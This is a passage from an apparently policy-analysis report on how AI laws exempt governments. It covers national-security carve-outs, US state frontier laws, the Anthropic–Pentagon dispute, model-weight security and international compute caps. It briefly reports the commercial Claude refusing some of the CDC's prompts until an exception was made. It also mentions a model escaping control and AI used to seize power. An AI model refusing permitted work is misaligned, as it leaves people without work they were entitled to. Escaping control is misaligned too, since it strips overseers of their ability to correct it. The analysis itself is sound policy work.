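- It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

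The convention's national security clause repeats that human rights law still applies, so "blanket exemption", the term used in Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), is a little too strong. But the clause adds no new way to check whether an intelligence agency obeys that law. The convention's exclusion of defence doesn't include the human rights condition. The European Commission's *COM(2025)265* (2025) traces this exclusion to the Council's founding statute, which already keeps defence out of its work.

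While governments were still negotiating the treaty, the Council's conference of non-governmental organisations (CINGO) set out its position in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023). The paper starts from the European Convention on Human Rights, which it calls the centrepiece of the Council's conventions. That convention, which dates from 1950, has no blanket exemption for intelligence work. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had to approve it in advance. The European Convention on Human Rights may therefore restrain European intelligence agencies' use of AI more than any other law does.

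### Federal agencies in the United States

No American statute sets general safety rules for the federal government's own AI. The main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train the people who operate it, keep humans involved, and let people appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, but must give written reasons.

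The memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a *national security system*. A federal statute defines such a system as one that handles classified information or whose use involves intelligence, code-breaking, military command, weapons, or other work critical to a military or intelligence mission. The definition excludes routine administration, so the memorandum can cover an AI system that calculates soldiers' pay but not one that helps select targets.

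Most agencies must publish a list of how they use AI, which lets citizens learn about programmes and object to them. The Department of Homeland Security's list, for example, includes Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by scanning their faces. The NSA does not publish such a list.

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a separate framework for national security systems. It prohibited some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights or removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. It also told agencies to list and test their high-impact systems, mostly out of public view. These limits were serious, but a later president can cancel or rewrite them without asking Congress. Congress supported human control of nuclear weapons in its defence bill for 2025, but only as a statement of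 policy.

### What state laws leave to Washington

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, defers to the federal government in several places (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of a developer's duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". If the Pentagon lawfully used a frontier model in a cyberattack, the developer's safety framework would not have to address that risk. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exclusion among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

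The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity, foreign governments, or California's own agencies. It also changes only the definition of catastrophic risk. The act separately requires developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury, whoever was using the model. If a model escaped control on a military base and injured a soldier, the developer would apparently have to report it to California.

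A federal contract could prevent that report. Under section 5(d), SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. "Strictly" suggests that inconvenience is not enough. But the agency and the company write the contract, so they can create a conflict that exempts the company from the state's rule. If the contract is classified, California may not know that this has happened.

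New York and Illinois copied the exclusion for lawful federal activity, but they differ from California in two ways. First, both define a "person", and therefore a developer, as an individual or a *nongovernmental* organisation, so a federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model would have no duties. California leaves the word undefined, although American courts usually presume that it excludes governments. Second, neither New York's list of exceptions nor the sections on developers in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mention federal contracts. To claim an exemption in either state, a military contractor would have to argue that federal law overrides state law.

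California may pass developers' incident reports to the federal government, but none of the three laws requires a federal agency to tell a state about an accident with the agency's own models.

### Intergovernmental immunity

Under a doctrine called *intergovernmental immunity*, states may not directly regulate federal bodies such as the Pentagon, or discriminate against the federal government, unless Congress clearly lets them. The doctrine dates to 1819, when the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the Bank of the United States. In 1920 the Court ruled that Maryland could not even punish a federal mail driver for lacking a state driving licence.

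States have more power over federal contractors, but cannot treat them worse than other companies. The leading recent case is about Hanford, a site in Washington State that once produced material for nuclear weapons. Most of the people cleaning it up work for private companies under federal contracts, according to Justia's *United States v. Washington* (2022). In 2018 the state made it easier for these workers, but not others, to get compensation for illness. The federal government pays these workers' claims, so the law raised its costs, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

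The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the state. Congress had let states apply their compensation laws on federal land but had not clearly let them discriminate against federal contractors. States may not single out these contractors for less favourable treatment, according to the *Supreme Court Report* from NAAG, the national association of state attorneys general.

For AI, the case suggests that a state can require incident reports from every frontier developer, including those that sell to the military, but cannot require extra audits only of companies that work for the Pentagon. Courts can also reject a law that treats everyone alike if it gives the state control over a federal task. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against a California ban on private detention centres because it would have stopped the federal government from detaining immigrants in the way it had chosen.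 A state ban on all AI for selecting military targets would probably fail for the same reason.

Lawsuits over military products face a similar barrier. In 1988 the Supreme Court considered the death of a Marine pilot who drowned because his crashed helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards, against the water. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer disclosed the dangers it knew about. A developer that built a military AI model to the Pentagon's specifications could use the same defence.

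### What remains uncovered

The exemptions matter most where governments already use AI heavily. Drones in Ukraine use software to stay on their targets after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In February 2024 American forces used algorithms from Project Maven, the programme Google had left, to help find targets for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Automated weapons can fail as badly as commercial products. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. No AI safety law would require an army to report such an accident to a civilian regulator.

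AI also makes *mass surveillance* cheaper. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff for a country of 16 million, but could listen to only a small share of its phone calls. Software can now transcribe and summarise every call it receives. American agencies also buy large amounts of data about people from commercial sellers, according to a report that the US director of national intelligence declassified in 2023. AI makes it much easier to combine such records into an account of where someone went and whom they met.

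Offensive cyber operations can harm people far from the intended target. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and secretly wrote a tool to exploit it. Someone stole the tool and published it in 2017, and within weeks North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. AI increases this risk because a model such as Anthropic's Mythos can find thousands of flaws. American officials have a procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for spying, but it is White House policy and its decisions are mostly secret.

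Most seriously, leaders could use AI to seize power or stay in office illegally. Until now they have needed many people to cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some of the soldiers sent to the parliament acted slowly or held back, and legislators voted the decree down within hours. Drones and software that obeyed one person would remove the need for that cooperation. Nobody has yet taken over a country this way, and armed forces still depend on people. But a ruler who had succeeded would control the courts and the police, so laws that punish such conduct afterwards would come too late.

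Even without the federal exclusion, the three state laws would not cover most of this, because their definitions of catastrophic risk require mass casualties or enormous damage from a single incident. A government could read everyone's messages for ten years without causing such an incident.

### Controls inside the government

Governments do have rules for their own security work, and a soldier who ignores a lawful order can go to prison. The weakness of these controls is that the people they restrain can often change them. In the United States the main ones are:

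| Control | Legal basis | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Defence Department policy | The department's leaders |
| Rules on agencies' use of AI | White House memoranda | The president |
| Inspectors general | Statute | Congress, though the president can remove individual inspectors |
| Congressional committees | The Constitution and Congress's own rules | Congress |
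| Courts | The Constitution and statutes | Judges who decline to hear a case, and Congress where a right comes from a statute |

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each strike, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Modulos, which sells compliance software, notes that this internal directive binds suppliers only through their contracts. The department's leaders can loosen the policy, but Congress requires the department to report changes to the defence committees.

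Military lawyers and inspectors general can see information that outsiders cannot, but they are independent only if they can object without losing their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defence Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued. In February 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The same offices would have to investigate misuse of AI, though none of these dismissals had to do with AI.

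Congress's strongest tool is its control of funding. In 2003 it cut off funds for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project that aimed to find terrorists by searching through large amounts of personal data. This shows that legislators can stop a surveillance programme when the public objects loudly enough, but journalists later reported that parts of the research had continued at the NSA under other names, with classified funding.

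Courts can issue orders that bind even a president, but someone must first bring a case that they agree to hear. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. This was very hard to prove because the targets were secret. Britain avoids part of this problem with a special tribunal that can investigate a complaint from someone who merely suspects surveillance. The tribunal can examine secret evidence, though the person who complained may never see it.

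### The dispute over the exemptions

Defenders of the exemptions say that other law already covers this work. The EU's official justification, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, is that the EU treaty leaves national security to member countries and that defence policy has a special character. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* also claims that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. This argument has some merit, since the law of war has detailed rules on whom soldiers may attack, while the AI Act's requirements for hiring software would be of little use in combat.

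But international law does not specify how to test a targeting model or how often it may be wrong, and no international inspector can enter a defence laboratory to check. International law has even fewer rules on spying. The justification is therefore fairly good for how armies fight, but weak for how governments develop AI and use it to watch people.

Secrecy is a better argument for the exemptions, because publishing a weapon's failure rate would show an enemy how to defeat it. But this is a reason not to publish, and most of the exemptions also remove the duty to test or assess a system at all. The Illinois law shows that secrecy and inspection can coexist. The auditor must see a company's unredacted documents, but to protect national security or trade secrets, the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies or notes.

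An inspector with a security clearance could examine an intelligence agency's AI in the same way and report to a legislative committee. The inspector would also need protection from being fired by the officials under inspection, which American inspectors general turned out to lack in January 2025.

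## Where rules on firms do constrain governments

Rules on companies might indirectly restrain governments, which would weaken the claim that domestic rules do little about government risk. Governments buy frontier AI from companies, and some try to steal it, so a company's contract terms or server security might restrict an army that no regulator can inspect. Legislatures also restrict some government bodies directly, including police forces and, in one unusual case, nuclear weapons plants.

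### A supplier's terms of use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether a supplier can limit what a government does with AI. Claude was the first frontier model on classified American networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

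According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two prohibitions.

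Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Pentagon leaders thought a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. They also worried about how exceptions would work in practice. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested in December that the military call the company in real time if it needed one.

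On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as too dangerous to use and the second as too important to do without. Amodei refused on 26 February, and the government took four measures over the next week:

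| Measure | Effect | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's order, 27 February | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase them out | Unlawful (August) |
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | No military contractor may do any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (August) |
| Designation under a 2010 procurement law, 3 March | Anthropic may not supply the Pentagon's national security systems | Unlawful (August) |
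| Exclusion under a 2018 supply-chain law, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors must remove Claude from the department's systems | Upheld (September) |

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole authority over cases under the 2018 law. In April, that court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed one company's financial losses against the risk of interfering with the supply of military AI during a war (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

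The government had meanwhile backed away from the total ban Hegseth had announced. The Justice Department told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

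On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had not given it a fair chance to respond. The 2010 law covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would or could do so. The company can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Michael had also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

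The D.C. Circuit reached a different result on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas traced the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. The 2018 law is broader than the 2010 one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read it to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good motives. Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The court also rejected the free speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

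Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later 17 former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, both the exclusion and Lin's ruling against the other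 measures remain in force.

#### How much the terms restrained the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms were a weak restraint even before the dispute. The company could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its policy. If an analyst had used Claude to search Americans' messages, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

Safeguards inside a model are harder to ignore. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous germs look the same whoever asks them. A safeguard meant for the public therefore restricted a government body automatically, but only until the agency complained and Anthropic worked with it to make an exception.

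The Pentagon could also buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day the deadline expired. Amodei called that deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo. By September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Even a complete court victory for Anthropic would not reverse this, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Google's weapons pledge had the same weakness in 2018, when other contractors took over Project Maven.

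Terms of use would restrict the Pentagon much more if every leading developer insisted on them. Developers have no agreement to do so, and each can win contracts by staying out of one. A state could not easily impose the terms, since courts would probably see a state law on military uses of AI as interfering with a federal task. Congress could impose them, but it could also directly ban the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance.

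The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may weaken even safeguards that a law requires. If what a developer does to a model matters regardless of its reasons, the Pentagon could presumably exclude a company whose model refuses some requests because state law requires it to. The court did not decide such a case.

There is a respectable argument that the Pentagon should win this dispute. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Soldiers need to know that their equipment will work, and voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument is stronger for weapons than for domestic surveillance, because voters can't easily oppose a programme they don't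 know about.

The dispute weakens the central claim only slightly. A private rule delayed two uses of one company's models, and it made the government state its demands in public and defend them in court. But it gave no one the power to stop those uses.

### Guarding model weights

Security duties, such as those in SB 53 and the EU AI Act, are a better counterexample, because they can constrain a government without its consent. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. A company that obeys a strong security rule makes it harder for a Chinese or Russian intelligence agency to copy the weights, even though no California official can inspect that agency.

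A common way to protect a model's weights is to limit how fast data can leave the company's secure servers. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief who has broken in would need about 23 days to copy the whole model, which gives the company time to notice. Companies can also require two employees to approve any access to the weights, so that a spy must recruit two people instead of one.

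How well such measures work depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model and five levels of security. The third level should stop criminal gangs and most disloyal employees. The fourth should stop a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency, with about 100 skilled people working for a year on a budget of $10 million. The fifth should stop such an agency's highest-priority operations, with perhaps 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion. Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that a company would probably need its government's help to get there.

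Companies' own documents suggest that they can stop many thieves but not a determined major power. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop criminals and most insiders. It explicitly excluded the most sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. In February 2026 Anthropic cited RAND's judgement about the fifth level when it explained why some safeguards were beyond any single developer.

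Ordinary insiders have also stolen AI secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. Ding pasted the material into a notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He did not take model weights, which are much larger, but an intelligence service could easily use the same method.

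The law requires less security than it would take to keep such services out. SB 53 lets each company choose its own level. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should plan for insiders and non-state outside attackers, but they can decide how far to prepare for other threats. A legislature could require the fourth security level for the most capable models without needing a treaty. The main objection is that this would be expensive and would slow researchers, who couldn't freely copy files. Because a company would be paying to reduce a danger that falls mostly on other people, security is a suitable subject for regulation.

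Even with better security, a rival can still train its own models, copy published methods or download an open-weight model. Better security also doesn't restrict the company's own government, and may even give it more influence, because a company that needs intelligence officers to vet its staff and test its defences becomes harder to separate from the state.

Even so, security duties require a real change to the claim, since national standards can reduce the danger from foreign governments when that danger depends on stealing from a domestic company. The reduction is probably modest today, because security is weakest against the most capable thieves.

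### States and cities that limit their own police

Legislatures can also bind the governments they belong to. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using face recognition. Boston, Minneapolis and other cities followed. The Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 bars state and local agencies from giving people a "social score" based on their behaviour. New York passed a law in 2024 that makes state agencies disclose some of their automated decision systems and keep humans in charge of them.

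These laws are possible because city councillors write them, not the police. Councillors control the police budget and answer to residents, who may dislike surveillance more than police chiefs do. Police forces are also easier to regulate than armies because they have no foreign rivals and operate with much less secrecy. Defence lawyers, for example, can ask in open court how officers identified a suspect.

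Police have sometimes evaded the bans. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run face searches for them at least five times since the ban, though the department said none had produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force.

New Orleans is a more serious case. Its rules allowed officers to use face recognition on still pictures to search for suspects in violent crimes, but not to track people live. In 2025 the *Post* reported that a private group with more than 200 cameras had been sending officers live alerts for about two years. The police chief had suspended the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

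All three evasions depended on someone outside the department who was free to do what its officers could not. A rule that also forbade officers to request or use outside searches would close much of this gap, but someone would still have to discover the requests. Journalists discovered them in these cases, and the officers had little reason to disclose them.

City rules don't apply to federal officers. Minneapolis doesn't let its own police use face recognition, but it could do nothing about the Mobile Fortify app when immigration officers used it there in early 2026.

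A state or city can refuse to help federal agencies. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. Under the same principle, a state may forbid its police to share data with federal agencies, although Congress can sometimes make sharing a condition of a grant. Since 2024 Illinois has barred its police from sharing licence plate records for immigration enforcement. In August 2025 the state's secretary of state announced that Flock, a company that runs plate-reading cameras for many police forces, had nevertheless let US border officers search Illinois data. Flock then paused its federal pilot programmes.

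A state's refusal to help matters most when the federal government has no substitute. It has a limited number of officers, and local police cameras cover streets where it has no cameras of its own. But it can train a model or intercept a foreign phone call without help from Illinois.

These laws show that the claim is too broad if "governments" includes every public body. Local rules reduce the danger from local agencies, though less than their wording suggests. The claim still holds for the agencies it was mainly meant to cover, which work in secret and can point to a foreign enemy.

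### Fines at nuclear weapons plants

Congress has let states punish the national security establishment in one field, environmental law. During the Cold War, American nuclear weapons plants dumped and leaked enormous amounts of toxic waste. Ohio sued the Energy Department over Fernald, a uranium plant near Cincinnati. In April 1992 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly allowed states to fine federal agencies for past violations of waste and water law.

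Congress responded within six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act. It made several changes to the law on hazardous waste:

- States could fine federal agencies for past violations as well as continuing ones.
- The Environmental Protection Agency could issue orders to other federal agencies, as it does to companies.
- The Energy Department had to list its *mixed waste*, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous, and agree with state or federal regulators on a plan for treating it at each site. It had three years before states could fine it for storing mixed waste in breach of the rules.

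A state fine is a heavier penalty for a federal site than a federal fine, because the money leaves the federal government. The act generally requires states to spend the money on environmental protection, so they can't use federal sites as a source of general revenue.

New Mexico used this power after an accident in February 2014, when a drum of waste from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory burst in an underground store elsewhere in the state. Workers had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the other contents. The accident exposed more than 20 people to small amounts of radiation and closed the store for nearly three years. New Mexico proposed penalties of $54 million, and the Energy Department settled by agreeing to spend about $74 million on roads, water systems and other projects in the state. The department also cut the yearly fee of the company that ran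 Los Alamos by about 90%.

In 2020 Washington State fined the US Department of Energy about $1 million for withholding data on the clean-up at Hanford, where the government had made plutonium. The fine may be a useful precedent for AI because it penalised a federal agency for denying information to a regulator.

The act gave states no say over nuclear weapons, including how many warheads the country builds, and the Energy Department still regulates most of the purely radioactive material at its own sites. Fines have not made the clean-up quick. Hanford began turning its tank waste into glass only in October 2025, more than 35 years after the federal government and the state first agreed on a schedule.

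The act's timing also limits what it can show about AI. Congress passed it less than a year after the Soviet Union collapsed. Hanford's last production reactor had closed in 1987, and Fernald had stopped making uranium in 1989, so states were mostly fining the government over waste from an arms race that had ended. Congress would have been much less likely to let Ohio fine Fernald in 1962, when the arms race was still under way, and AI resembles nuclear weapons at that stage more than in 1992.

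Waste is also easier to detect than dangerous software because it seeps into rivers, where a state can take samples without entering the plant. An escaped AI agent might leave traces on other people's computers, but New Mexico would have nothing to measure if a model selected the wrong targets abroad.

The act disproves the strongest version of the claim, that outsiders can never penalise a defence establishment. Congress could adapt it to AI by letting state inspectors with security clearances see reports of accidents at federal AI laboratories and fine laboratories that hide accidents. Like hazardous waste law, such a law would regulate laboratory safety and leave the federal government to decide the purpose of the work.

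### When a government takes over development

Rules on companies restrain governments only while companies develop the AI. A government could take over development by becoming a company's largest customer and directing its research by contract, using emergency powers to give government orders priority, buying the company, or building its own laboratory.

Some people have called for a project of this kind. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds humans at all mental tasks. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department combines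 federal supercomputers and scientific data with companies' models. The mission is a research partnership, but it gives the department more of what it would need for a takeover.

Supporters of a government-run project reasonably argue that it could protect model weights with the help of intelligence agencies, would end the race between American companies, and would put elected leaders in charge of a technology that might otherwise make a few executives extremely powerful. But the project would no longer have an outside regulator. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws cover only nongovernmental developers, and California's does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract. Most of the rules would therefore stop applying, even if the same staff were training the same model in the same building.

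Even if AI companies continue to exist, a government could shield them from liability. During the Second World War, DuPont built and ran Hanford's plutonium plant for its costs and a fee of one dollar, and the government agreed to cover the company's liabilities. An AI developer with a similar deal would have little to fear from lawsuits.

From 1946 the US Atomic Energy Commission ran the nuclear weapons programme, and from 1954 it also licensed private reactors while promoting nuclear power. Critics thought it could not do all of this impartially, and Congress split it up in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now licenses civilian reactors and can shut them down. The weapons plants passed to what became the Energy Department, which largely regulates itself. In 1988 Congress created a separate safety board that can inspect the plants and publish recommendations, but the energy secretary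 may reject them.

Watts Bar, a power station in Tennessee, has both civilian and military uses. Since 2003 one of its reactors has made tritium, a gas that increases the power of nuclear warheads. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes sure the reactor can do this safely, but has no say in how the Energy Department uses the tritium. A regulator of AI companies would be in a similar position if it checked a model's security before the Pentagon put the model in a weapon.

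In Britain, by contrast, the civilian nuclear regulator has licensed the Atomic Weapons Establishment's main site, where the country makes its warheads, since 1997. The regulator does not control warhead design, but it can prosecute the operator for unsafe work. In 2018 a court fined the operator £1 million after an electrical accident nearly injured a worker. The licence stayed in force after the Ministry of Defence took the establishment back from a private consortium in 2021.

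The British licence survived because it applies to a dangerous site whoever owns it, whereas New York's AI law applies to a type of owner. A legislature worried about a government takeover could likewise apply its AI law to any training run above a certain size, including the government's own. National governments could still exempt themselves later, but they would have to change the law openly rather than escape it by buying the company.

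## Combining domestic rules with international strategies

A parliament can put its own army's laboratories under a regulator, as Britain has done for nuclear safety, but it cannot regulate a rival's. Emery-Xu and colleagues think only four arrangements might restrain several armed forces at once. Governments could keep military AI within a small group of countries, limit its development and check that everyone complies, or hand it to a single international body. Without any agreement, one country or company could also get so far ahead that it dictates terms to the rest.

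The first three strategies depend on domestic law. Treaties bind governments, but companies own most of the chips and models, so each government has to pass its treaty obligations on to them by law.

### Non-proliferation with norms of use

Emery-Xu and colleagues call the club *NPT+*, after the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would keep the technology from spreading, agree on norms for using it themselves, and compensate the countries they exclude. For AI, members could give those countries access to strong models over the internet, but not the model weights or the chips needed for training.

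The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers. Its other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors, and in return they receive help with nuclear energy. About 190 countries have joined, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Great powers like this kind of bargain because it lets them keep what they have. They also have less to fear from cheating, since a tenth nuclear power would change the balance of power far less than the first one did. Monitoring goods at a border is also less intrusive than inspecting a laboratory.

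Part of such a regime already exists for AI. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each nuclear good that exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

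Companies in the countries that impose export controls still want to sell to the countries those controls target. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, and by November 2026 his administration was tightening the rules again. Controls also tend to weaken when the threat that prompted them fades. After the Cold War, Western countries replaced a strict export regime with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, including Russia. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia has obstructed updates to the arrangement's control lists. The other members cannot expel Russia because they decide everything by consensus.

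A more basic objection is that non-proliferation does little to restrain the club's own members. This mattered less for nuclear weapons once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, because extra warheads brought little advantage. If a stronger AI system always brings a further advantage, the United States and China will keep cutting corners on safety, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that NPT+ would not be enough in that case. They add that a threatened country with few chips may skip safety work to keep up.

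NPT+ needs domestic laws that require export licences, penalise smuggling, make chip sellers and cloud companies check who their customers are, and require strong security for model weights. Security matters because stopping a shipment of chips achieves little if the buyer can steal the finished model. Legislators would also have to decide what to do about developers who publish their weights.

### Verified limits on development

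Limits on development would restrain the club's members too. Governments could agree on a cap that each enforces at home, perhaps with an outside body to monitor them. A stronger version would give an international agency some control over development itself, so that nobody could start a large training run without its permission.

The cap would almost certainly apply to computing power, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a program is for. They would have to discover a violation before the cheat gained a decisive advantage. The time a forbidden training run takes is

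*t* = *C* / (*N* × *r*)

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of chips, and *r* the useful operations each chip performs per second. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations and *r* is 4 × 10¹⁴, roughly what one of Nvidia's H100 chips manages. With 100,000 chips, a cheat would reach the cap in 29 days, so an inspector who visited every six months would have about a one-in-six chance of arriving during the run. With 10,000 chips it would take 289 days, and the inspector would be sure to visit in time, but only if they knew about the site. A site with 10,000 chips is much easier to hide.

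The cap would also become outdated. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the number of operations fell at that rate, the cap would have to drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations within four years to prevent the same abilities, and many more organisations would own enough chips to exceed it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that experts regularly revise the cap and lower it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing than before. They also propose building limits into the chips, though they acknowledge that some of this hardware is not ready.

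Emery-Xu and colleagues raise two objections that better technology would not remove. Countries often keep agreements because they expect retaliation if they cheat, but one successful violation might make the cheating country too powerful to punish. A cap could also hold several rivals just short of a breakthrough, which would maximise the number of countries with a reason to cheat. The researchers think such limits would be easiest to agree on before any country has a large lead to give up.

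Domestic law would have to turn the cap into a prohibition with penalties, make companies declare their large data centres, and give foreign inspectors a right of entry. It would also have to bind the government's own laboratories, which the US state laws on frontier developers do not.

### Whether great powers have ever accepted such limits

Emery-Xu and colleagues list arms control treaties from 1868, when European powers renounced small exploding bullets, to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. They find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Major powers did ban biological weapons in 1972, but British analysts had judged that these weapons added almost no deterrence beyond that of the hydrogen bomb. The United States accepted limits on missile defences the same year, when they barely worked, and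 withdrew from the treaty once they looked more promising.

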